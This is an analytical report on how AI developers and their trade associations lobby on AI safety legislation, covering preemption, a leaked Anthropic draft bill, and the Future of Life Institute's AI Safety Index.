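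Anthropic's opposition is consistent with its 2024 letter to Newsom, which praised SB 1047 for connecting a company's liability to the quality of its safety plan. Anthropic would also have benefited from the protection it opposed, and a position against a company's own interest is better evidence of conviction than one that requires no sacrifice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that expects to be sued less than its rivals, or that markets itself on safety, might gain from keeping liability in place.

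A tracker also needs to record the date of each position, because OpenAI quickly reversed its position on Illinois legislation. A tracker that stores one position per company per law will show only the position OpenAI held when someone last updated the page.

### Does Anthropic support or oppose preemption?

In June 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it in *The New York Times*, saying ten years was far too long given the pace of the technology, and asked for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Three months later Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but said federal rules would suit frontier AI safety better than "a patchwork of state regulations".

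That remark differed little from Anthropic's earlier position, although the Future of Life Institute described it as "deviating from its previous stance". The op-ed had already paired opposition to the ban with a request for federal rules. A year earlier, in the SB 1047 letter, Anthropic had written that catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level" but that Congress was unlikely to act in time. The company had consistently preferred federal rules and had opposed preempting state laws with nothing to replace them. Those views are compatible, but a column headed "preemption: for or against" cannot record both.

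Companies can use the same word about AI laws while taking different positions on them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both used the word "patchwork" about state AI rules, but OpenAI was asking California not to add its own requirements, while Anthropic was endorsing a California bill that added some. Software that classified statements by their wording would put the two companies in the same category.

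In June 2026, Anthropic restated its condition, telling Congress to leave state AI rules alone unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). A tracker could code this position by recording whether each company would accept preemption with no federal safety standard and, if not, what the standard would have to contain. Companies can be vague about the second point, because "rigorous" and "strong" mean little until someone writes the clauses. In Anthropic's case, someone wrote them and the text became public.

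### What OpenAI told European officials

Companies' private statements have become public through freedom of information requests as well as leaks. In June 2023, TIME reported on documents about OpenAI's contacts with EU officials, which it had obtained from the European Commission through such a request. The EU AI Act was still a draft, and one dispute was whether to classify general-purpose models as "high-risk", which would have brought stricter requirements.

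According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. It also pushed to delay transparency requirements and limit liability for general-purpose models. Google and Meta took similar positions. Google argued that duties should shift to the companies that put a model to use, and Meta sought exemptions for openly released models.

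The documents embarrassed OpenAI more because it was publicly calling for regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later, the documents showed that the company had asked European officials for lighter rules.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because OpenAI sent the Commission its main paper in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the hearing. The paper concerned GPT-3 and similar systems, while Altman's proposal was for models above some threshold of capability. OpenAI could have honestly held both views, or changed its mind in those eight months. A tracker should use the date on the document. The institute's table instead dates the lobbying to 2023, the year of TIME's article, which makes the two positions appear simultaneous.

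The documents show that OpenAI sought weaker duties for its own kind of product and that the public learned of this only when a journalist asked for the files. This counts against the company on transparency and support for strong regulation, but the evidence on its honesty is mixed.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the text was genuine. The natural comparison is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July and based on their June draft.

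Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

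Under Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws.

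Safety advocates objected to almost every part of this. In the fullest critique, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would certify themselves, without standards or licenses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules as the technology advanced.

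The court procedure drew the most anger. A judge would decide each case "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.

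These critics campaign for strict rules, and Encode's president sits on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute. But their main points are about the draft's text, which anyone can check. Hashim also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models escaping control and automated AI research, and found that the two bills handled most state laws similarly. The complaint about preemption was mostly that Anthropic offered the states less in exchange.

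#### How Anthropic replied

Anthropic's descriptions of the document changed over seven weeks. On the day of publication, a spokesperson called it a bill that represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, a public proposal from June, and said these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, called it discussion language for a few offices that had asked what the framework would look like as law. In December, Amodei wrote that it was not even a first draft of a complete bill. He had not read it, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said his team had exceeded the intended scope of the work.

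*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Cimino's statement, which is the most detailed defense. Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted to preempt state law only in return for a "very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said the company would rewrite the language to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not pass a safety law that left other regulation unconstrained. This is plausible, because LawAI's commentary on the June draft describes Obernolte spending months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed.

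On blocking, Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace hazards, while guarding against abuse of a substantial power. He accepted that the bar should not be so high that the government never used the power. He said the thresholds came from California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI policy, replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He concluded that the government should stop a model first and argue afterwards. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information inside the company.

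Amodei argued in his December post that agencies with unlimited discretion never have to follow a disciplined process, and may end up more lenient than agencies that must justify themselves to a court. A rule that sounds lax could therefore be strict in practice. This is a testable claim about regulators and needs examples, but he gave none. His company also had a reason to fear discretion, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to take its models offline that summer. LawAI has likewise criticized the use of legally doubtful powers against AI companies without due process. The concern is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why the draft directed judges to weigh only one side's harms.

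#### Did the draft match Anthropic's public position?

The proposal Anthropic circulated mostly matched its public position on testing and audits, both of which it had called for in June, but not its position on preemption. The company had said publicly that it would accept a federal override of state laws only in exchange for rigorous federal rules. It then circulated an override tied to a federal standard that left evaluators unlicensed. Amodei has since called that override too broad.

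In September 2026, Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53. But the text his staff gave to Congress would have overridden state laws on independent evaluation. Anthropic might answer that a national evaluation system would make state ones unnecessary, but the national system it drafted was weaker.

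Amodei says Anthropic has advocated the same positions everywhere, and that they match its published frameworks. He admits mistakes in execution but denies any difference in substance. A tracker can record that denial and still take the document into account. Legislative text that a company's lobbyists give to congressional offices is part of the company's lobbying, whether or not the chief executive has read it. Otherwise, any company could disown a leaked position by making sure its chief executive never saw the drafts.

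The tracker should also include Anthropic's later statements, as a new entry with a new date. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a law built on risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the pace of development. In December, Amodei added that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor for the states, not a ceiling. That goes further than anything in the leaked draft. It came after a month and a half of criticism, so Anthropic may have changed its mind or only what it was willing to say. Its support for actual bills in 2027 will be better evidence than either statement.

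### Bargaining that left no document

A dated letter or draft shows what a company asked for, how it worded the request, and what conditions it attached. But most of the bargaining over a bill happens in meetings and phone calls, and a company can get a clause changed without putting its position on it in writing.

According to Amodei's post in 凤凰网, for example, Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft that fed into SB 53, but the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be "at least neutral". Amodei did not name the company. If the account is right, a developer traded its neutrality for a weaker law and left no public trace. The Future of Life Institute's table lists OpenAI, Meta and xAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53. The company could be any of these three, or Google, whose association openly opposed the bill.

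Amodei also wrote that most of Anthropic's policy work on state laws and preemption took place in private, and that an investor had threatened the company to make it oppose SB 1047 outright. A file of letters would not show any of this. Outsiders cannot verify his account, and he was defending the company's record when he gave it. The other participants could confirm or correct it, but so far they have mostly not spoken.

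Leaks fill some of these gaps, but they expose some companies more than others. Somebody has to have a document, want to release it and find a journalist who thinks it newsworthy. A company that circulates a complete draft bill is therefore more exposed than one that asks for the same changes over the phone. Journalists also have more reason to publish a document that conflicts with a company's public image, so leaks about a company with a reputation for caring about safety are more likely to be published. Freedom of information requests have a different bias, because they produce only documents that public bodies hold and agree to release.

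The timing of a leak alone can change a company's standing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic, to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, more than four months before Politico published the leaked draft. A tracker should correct Anthropic's entry to reflect the leak, but it has no basis for ranking Anthropic below companies whose drafts have stayed private.

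## Trade associations and other bodies that lobby for AI companies

Google took no public position on SB 315, the Illinois law that requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers. But on June 5, 2026, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which Google and Meta both say they belong to, asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill. A tracker that recorded only what companies do in their own names would have no entry for either company on SB 315.

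### What the associations asked for in Illinois

CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) is a two-page letter objecting only to the bill's audit requirement. CCIA argued that nobody certifies or licenses auditors of AI developers, and that these auditors have no agreed standards to apply. It wanted Illinois to follow Virginia, which had told a state agency to study whether independent verification was feasible. CCIA wrote that before requiring audits, Illinois should find out whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would use, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they need licenses.

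These questions are reasonable, and the safety advocates who attacked Anthropic's leaked bill also worried about unlicensed evaluators. But the audits would not start until January 2028, which left a year and a half to develop standards. CCIA also asked for a veto of the whole bill without objecting to any other part of it.

NetChoice (2026), another association with Google and Meta as members, had asked for a veto three days earlier. As a fallback, it suggested that Pritzker strike only the audit clause. A tracker that coded both associations as "opposed" would not record that difference.

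The two letters also share most of two sentences. Both associations wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for such audits, then listed the same three missing things in the same order: certification standards, licensing structures and oversight mechanisms. One association may have copied the other, or someone may have sent both the same draft. The sender could equally have been a company that belongs to both, a law firm or a member of either association's staff. A company could clear this up by publishing any text it gave to its associations.

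Before the bill passed, a third group, the Consumer Technology Association, wrote to State Senator Mary Edly-Allen to warn against passing broad AI rules at the end of the session without enough deliberation (*CTA Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315*, 2026). Google and Meta belong to this association too, so at least three of their associations criticized the bill while neither company took a public position.

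NetChoice told Pritzker that no regulated company could realistically comply with the Illinois law's audit requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers that the law would audit, still supported it. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company facing penalties of up to $3 million is unlikely to endorse a duty it thinks impossible, though OpenAI's endorsement doesn't prove that auditors will be ready by 2028.

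### The earlier bills in California and New York

Associations had played the same part a year earlier in California. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, reprints much of a joint letter from CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a national network of technology executives. They opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Among other changes, they wanted:

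- an end to a developer's duties once an unaffiliated company had substantially modified its model;
- stronger protection for trade secrets;
- no special whistleblower rules for AI companies;
- at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

All of these would have weakened the bill. But the associations also objected that it covered only developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too. California's expert group had made the same point. Changing this threshold would have extended the bill to more developers, though it might also have turned start-ups against it.

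By the time of that letter, legislators had already changed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These amendments may be part of the compromise that Amodei described, in which the bill's author made concessions to keep one large developer neutral. The analysis doesn't name the opponents whose concerns prompted each change.

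One of those opponents, the Business Software Alliance, names OpenAI as a member in a footnote to its letter *Senate Bill 53* (2025). The letter, sent two weeks before the amendments, opposed the bill outright and called its reliance on outside audits premature. The Future of Life Institute's entry for OpenAI on SB 53 leaves out that OpenAI belonged to an association trying to defeat the bill.

Less than a year later, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, whose audits start two years before those the alliance had considered premature. OpenAI may have changed its mind or may never have agreed with the alliance, and its membership is not enough to tell which.

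CCIA and Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York City technology companies, urged New York Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. They argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote to state leaders objecting to the bill's scope and approach.

The Future of Life Institute attributes these letters differently for Meta and Google. It writes that Meta opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups", but that "industry groups with ties to Google DeepMind" opposed it. Google and Meta both belong to CCIA and Tech:NYC, so the institute treats the same two letters as Meta's own opposition but only as the opposition of groups connected to Google. Meta has closer ties, since it co-founded Tech:NYC and belongs to the AI Alliance. That may justify different treatment, but a tracker should state its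 rule for attributing letters to companies.

### Who belongs to which association

The table below combines the companies' own lists with announcements and letters from the associations. It shows only publicly documented ties, so a company missing from a row may still be a member.

| Association | Position | Developers with a recorded tie |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Opposed SB 53 unless amended; opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Google, Meta |
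| TechNet | Opposed SB 53 unless amended | Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed SB 53 unless amended | Google, Meta |
| Business Software Alliance | Opposed SB 53 | OpenAI |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed SB 53 | Google |
| Consumer Technology Association | Opposed SB 53; raised concerns about SB 315 | Google, Meta |
| NetChoice | Opposed SB 315 | Google, Meta |
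| Tech:NYC | Opposed the RAISE Act | Google, Meta |
| AI Alliance | Opposed the RAISE Act | Meta |
| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | Opposed chip export-control bills in 2026 | Google, Meta; Anthropic until September 2026 |

The entries for Google and Meta are the most reliable, but they come from 2025 lists, so they don't prove that either company was still a member of CCIA in June 2026. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists the groups that receive "the most substantial contributions" from its US policy team, but doesn't state the amounts or the cut-off. It also mixes associations that Google belongs to with charities and think tanks that it only funds. Meta separates the two but calls its list "representative", so it may be incomplete.

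Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI do not appear to publish comparable lists. Evidence of Anthropic's and OpenAI's memberships comes mostly from the associations. TechNet announced both companies as new members in undated press releases, so it is unclear whether either belonged when TechNet wrote about SB 53. There is no record linking xAI to any association in the table.

A company can also edit its own list. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that Google had removed 58 groups related to diversity in one update, along with smaller numbers of local chambers of commerce, universities and technology policy groups. Google told CNBC that it had given $75,000 in 2024 to one of the 58, the National Network to End Domestic Violence. That group appears on Google's list for 2025. A group's absence from a list is therefore poor evidence that the company paid it nothing, and these lists belong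 in a tracker's archive too.

#### Board seats and dues

A board seat ties a company to a trade association more closely than membership alone. TechNet lists Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer and president of global affairs, on its Executive Council. Google's head of government affairs works directly with Walker, so Walker has authority over Google's lobbying and also helps lead an association that lobbied on SB 53. This doesn't show that he saw or approved the SB 53 letter.

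For other associations, a tracker can use Form 990, the annual return that most American nonprofits file with the IRS. It lists an association's directors and total income, but the public version does not have to show how much each member paid.

Google's and Meta's lists don't show how much each company pays in dues either. Other companies disclose more. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* shows that the consulting firm paid ITI $250,000, of which $43,750 went to lobbying. Amazon commits in its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) to naming every association, coalition and similar group that its policy office paid at least $10,000, and acknowledges that many of them lobby on its behalf.

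Accenture's figures show that a company can publish both numbers, though they don't indicate what Google or Meta pays. Developers already count the lobbying share of their dues in their federal totals, so they should have an estimate for each association.

### Is a member responsible for what its association lobbies for?

Google and Meta say that the trade associations they belong to do not necessarily speak for them. Meta tells readers not to treat its memberships as endorsements because it does not always agree with the groups it works with. Google says on *Transparency*, a page about its political activity, that it respects associations' "independence and agency" to set their own positions. NetChoice, a trade association, ended its Illinois letter with a note that its views were not necessarily those of its members.

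These disclaimers are partly right. Companies join associations for help with tax, trade or privacy law, and may care little about an AI bill. Associations usually look for a position that most members can accept, so some members will disagree with it. The Consumer Technology Association has more than 1,200 members, which cannot all approve every letter. Google's list also includes both the libertarian Cato Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress, so it would be unreasonable to hold Google to every position they take.

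The disclaimers are less convincing for trade associations than for think tanks, because a trade association's job is to represent its members. CCIA told Pritzker that it represents "a broad cross-section" of technology firms and that state rules could significantly affect them. A governor pays attention to such a letter largely because of the companies behind it, and members that disagree but say nothing still add to its influence.

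Members can also set conditions on how their dues are spent. Google forbids associations to spend its dues on political expenditures such as campaigns, repeats the ban in a letter with every payment, and reserves the right to stop paying if they break it. It sets no such condition on lobbying against AI safety laws. A fair objection to such a condition is that associations would become mouthpieces for whichever members paid most. A company that disagrees with its association can instead publish its own position, as OpenAI did on SB 315 despite belonging to an association that had opposed mandatory audits in California.

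A company can also leave an association. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was quitting ITI, one of Washington's main technology associations. A week earlier, ITI had urged the Senate and House armed services committees to remove three export-control bills from the annual defense bill. One of them was the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Anthropic had listed in its lobbying reports.

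Anthropic's departure shows that leaving is possible, at least for a company with its own lobbyists. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted against its own interests, because limits on chip exports also hold back its Chinese rivals. Quitting over a bill that would bind Anthropic itself would have been stronger evidence. Leaving also removes a dissenting voice from the association, so a tracker shouldn't always rate it above staying and objecting.

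Sometimes a company removes doubt about its position by signing in its own name. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* covers Senator Ted Cruz's plan for AI and the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. It names Meta as well as three trade associations, TechNet, NetChoice and ITI. Google belongs to all three associations but is not on the list. Meta's support is therefore direct lobbying, while Google is connected to the bill only through its associations.

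#### What would settle a particular case

To judge Google's responsibility for the CCIA letter, an outsider would need to know whether CCIA's board, a committee of members or CCIA's staff acting alone approved it. Drafts and emails would show whether Google's staff had proposed any of the text. A written objection from Google dated before June 5 would show that it had dissented inside the association. Google's later messages to CCIA or to Illinois officials would show what it did once it knew of the letter.

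If Google's staff wrote the letter, it was Google's own lobbying under CCIA's name. If Google objected and was overruled, it is answerable only for staying silent in public and continuing to fund CCIA. If CCIA's staff acted without asking members, the main question is how Google responded. Outsiders cannot currently tell which of these happened, though Google and CCIA could publish these records.

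Google's position in the Massachusetts dispute over evaluations every four months suggests some dislike of frequent mandatory checks. This does not settle the matter, because OpenAI took the same side even though it had endorsed yearly audits in Illinois.

A fair entry for Google on SB 315 would record that the company belonged to associations that asked for a veto and that it did not publicly disagree with them. "Google opposed SB 315" would go beyond the evidence. Meta's silence needs the same note, since Meta belongs to the same associations. Closer ties, such as a board seat, should count for more, and the climate tracker LobbyMap has a formula for weighting them.

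### Less visible channels

Think tanks and universities supply research and expert witnesses that officials rely on, though they rarely ask officials to veto a bill. Google's list of groups it funds includes the Brookings Institution, the American Enterprise Institute, Georgetown and Columbia, but does not give the purpose of the payments. The list covers only payments from the US policy team, so research grants from other parts of Google may be missing. Funding alone does not show that a company bought a scholar's conclusions. Google and Meta both list Access Now, a digital rights group that often criticizes large technology companies.

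A coalition's name can reveal almost nothing about its aims. Google lists a "Coalition for Common Sense", and Meta a "Coalition to Empower Our Future". Someone has to look up each group's members, funding and positions before a tracker can use the entry. The Tech Oversight Project's tracker excludes spending on think tanks and academic centers. It also excludes all state lobbying, including the letters to Governors Pritzker and Hochul.

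The hardest money to trace goes through politically active nonprofits, such as 501(c)(4) organizations, that usually don't have to name their donors publicly. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), and its $20 million donation from Anthropic is public because Anthropic announced it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups and to super PACs such as Leading the Future before the 2026 midterms. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, treats this as one industry's influence operation, although the donors it names include both Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future, who funded opposite sides of the debate over regulation.

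For the 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. The researchers asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some policy goals too heavily over others.

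Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came up in 13. Ten experts described academic capture, in which industry shapes research or the views of researchers, and nine described companies' control over information that policymakers need.

These counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much influence it had. Seventeen experts are too few to represent the field, and they spoke before the large AI super PACs existed and before the state laws discussed here passed. Later work, including the Campaign Legal Center's report and Public Citizen's count of lobbyists, has mostly measured donations and registered lobbying because those leave public records. Agenda-setting, the channel the experts mentioned most often, usually leaves no public record.

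## Whether existing scorecards of AI companies assess lobbying

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses AI companies' positions on safety laws, but not how well they disclose their lobbying. It has covered lobbying since its first edition in December 2024, as one of dozens of indicators, without a separate grade. None of the 37 indicators in the latest edition covers whether a company publishes its positions on bills, the dues it pays to trade associations or its meetings with officials. The index is still useful evidence of what companies want from legislators.

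### How the lobbying indicator has changed

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index sorts facts about each company into indicators and groups the indicators into domains that outside reviewers grade. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had an indicator called "Lobbying on safety regulations" and a separate one for testimony to policymakers. By July 2025 the institute had moved the lobbying indicator to another domain and dropped the one for testimony. Late that year it renamed the lobbying indicator "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations".

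| Edition | Name of the indicator | Domain | Indicators in the domain | Share of overall grade with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Lobbying on safety regulations | Transparency & Communication | 5 | 3.3% |
| July 2025 | Lobbying on AI Safety Regulations | Governance & Accountability | 5 | 3.3% |
| July 2026 | Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations | Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

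The July 2025 definition covered "lobbying or public advocacy that influences laws and policies related to AI safety". The current one is broader. It covers a company's part in "proactively shaping or responding to laws and regulations concerning AI safety", and the evidence can include:

- public statements, testimony and responses to government consultations;
- membership of trade associations or coalitions that lobby on safety;
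- help with drafting laws and technical standards.

The broader definition gave the Future of Life Institute something to record for Chinese companies. In July 2025 it had found no public information on lobbying by DeepSeek. In its next evidence sheet, it noted that DeepSeek had helped to draft a voluntary Chinese standard on the security of generative AI, and that Alibaba had helped to draft a binding one on labeling AI-generated content. But the sheet doesn't show what either company argued for, and the standard DeepSeek worked on doesn't mention the risks of the most advanced models. These entries are evidence that the companies had access to the drafting process, but not that they supported safety rules.

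The 2026 sheet also covers political money, including Anthropic's donation to Public First Action and Greg Brockman's role in Leading the Future, but it does not use federal lobbying reports.

Some of the evidence became less precise between editions. The July 2025 sheet listed "No publicly available information found" for xAI on the EU AI Act and on federal preemption. The late 2025 sheet from the Future of Life Institute changed this to "No public stance", which turns the result of a search into a claim about the company, although it presented the entry as a recap of the earlier one. The 2026 sheet also repeats Google's and Meta's positions on California's SB 1047 but omits the links to their letters, so readers have to go back two editions, to the July 2025 sheet, to check them.

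### How reviewers turn the evidence into grades

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. It organized the evidence into six domains:

- risk assessment;
- current harms;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

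Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A+ to F in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall grade.

Reviewers did not grade individual indicators, and each decided how much weight to give lobbying relative to the nine other indicators in Information Sharing. If all ten had counted equally, lobbying would have made up 1/10 × 1/6 = 1/60, or about 1.7%, of the overall grade. Improving from F to A+ on lobbying would then have raised a company's overall score by 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points, which is less than a fifth of Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

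The reviewers' weights are unknown. Lobbying could have counted for anywhere from none of the overall grade, if they all ignored it, to a sixth, if they all considered nothing else in the domain. The domain's other indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has signed the EU's code of practice and whether it answered the institute's own survey. If the indicators were weighted equally, answering the survey would matter as much as a company's whole record on AI legislation.

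The institute also gave reviewers a written scale for the domain. A company at the top "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards", one in the middle takes "mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation", and one at the bottom sends messages that undermine regulation or mislead the public about risk.

The scale combines these positions, openness about models and governance, and cooperation with outsiders. It therefore cannot classify a company that publishes every lobbying letter it writes but opposes every safety law.

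### Why the grades do not yield a lobbying score

The table below gives the 2026 results for the five American developers, with the institute's summary of what reviewers wrote about their policy work.

| Company | Information Sharing | Overall | Reviewers' comments on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ (2.66) | Generally positive engagement |
| OpenAI | B- | C (2.28) | More hostile to safety regulation, with shifting positions |
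| Google DeepMind | B- | C (2.01) | "Largely uncooperative on policy" |
| Meta | D+ | D+ (1.32) | Adversarial towards safety regulation |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | Largely silent, apart from Musk's support for SB 1047 |

The Information Sharing grades cover more than lobbying, so they can't be read as a ranking on it, even though the company with the most favorable comments has the highest grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-, and the scale reserves a B for companies that publicly support most safety initiatives. That description doesn't fit a company that reviewers found hostile or uncooperative on policy, so other indicators probably raised its grade.

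A company with an overall grade of B- could have received anything from an F to an A+ for lobbying. Suppose a reviewer weights all ten indicators equally and gives a company an F for lobbying and a B, worth 3.0, for everything else. The average is 27/10 = 2.7, which is a B-. A company that earns a B- on all ten indicators gets the same overall grade, as does one with an A+ for lobbying and an average of about 2.5 on the rest. With unequal weights, many more combinations would produce a B-.

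The reviewers' individual grades might narrow this down, but the Future of Life Institute keeps them confidential, so readers cannot tell whether two reviewers agreed about OpenAI's lobbying or sharply disagreed.

Comparing editions looks more promising because the lobbying indicator moved. It was part of Governance and Accountability in July 2025 but not by July 2026. Over that year, the governance grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rose, while Anthropic's fell from A- to B. One would expect this if the indicator had been raising Anthropic's grade and lowering the other three.

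But xAI's governance grade fell from C- to F over the same period, and the only July 2025 evidence on its lobbying was one favorable post by Musk. Removing that post is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Two reviewers also left the panel and three joined, and the evidence on whistleblowing, which accounts for three of the domain's four remaining indicators, was a year newer. Nobody can separate the effect of moving the lobbying indicator from the effects of these other changes.

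Reviewers may also use evidence that is not on the sheet, and the first edition encouraged them to add their own insights. This might explain why reviewers in 2026 criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53 even though the sheet listed no public stance. The criticism may be right, but readers cannot trace it to a document.

#### The advice on policy positions

The institute comes closest to judging lobbying in its advice to individual companies. In July 2026 it told OpenAI to "align public-policy positions with stated safety commitments". It gave Google DeepMind the same advice, but referred to commitments "from leadership", presumably meaning Demis Hassabis. A year earlier it had treated the problem as one of organization, advising Google DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team.

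The advice compares a company's positions with its own commitments, whereas the grading scale rewards support for stronger rules.

A company that received no such advice may still lobby in ways that don't match its commitments. Neither Meta nor xAI received any, although reviewers called Meta's stance adversarial and saw a gap between Musk's communications and xAI's. The institute gives each company only three or four main recommendations and may have considered others more urgent. Its first recommendation to xAI, for example, was to build a substantial safety team.

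### What the company survey leaves out

The institute could learn about undisclosed lobbying by asking companies, and it already sends them a survey. The 2026 version has 34 questions:

- 16 on whistleblowing;
- six on outside testing before a model's release;
- three on companies' internal use of their models;
- nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

None of the questions is about lobbying, trade associations or positions on bills. The closest is about whether a company's whistleblowing policy covers misleading statements to regulators and others about what its AI can do.

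Although it was not specifically asked about public policy, OpenAI used a text box for additional information to link to its proposals on economic growth, superintelligence, child sexual exploitation and the protection of teenagers. It did not mention any bill it had supported or opposed. Without a specific question to answer, a company might be expected to list the policies it is happy to advertise.

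A few questions on lobbying would probably get some useful answers. Five of the nine companies responded in 2026, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, compared with three of seven in July 2025. The institute publishes the responses in full, and companies sometimes use them to describe documents that outsiders can't see. For instance, Meta described protections in a whistleblowing policy that it does not publish in full. But xAI, whose views on legislation are the hardest to find, failed to respond in 2026 for the first time since the index began.

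The index's treatment of whistleblowing would also be a good model for lobbying. It has separate indicators for whether a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and the company's record. Lobbying could have separate indicators for whether a company discloses its positions, how complete the disclosure is, and what the company lobbied for. Each indicator would need its own grade, since reviewers could otherwise merge the three in the domain grade.

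### Does the institute's campaigning bias the index?

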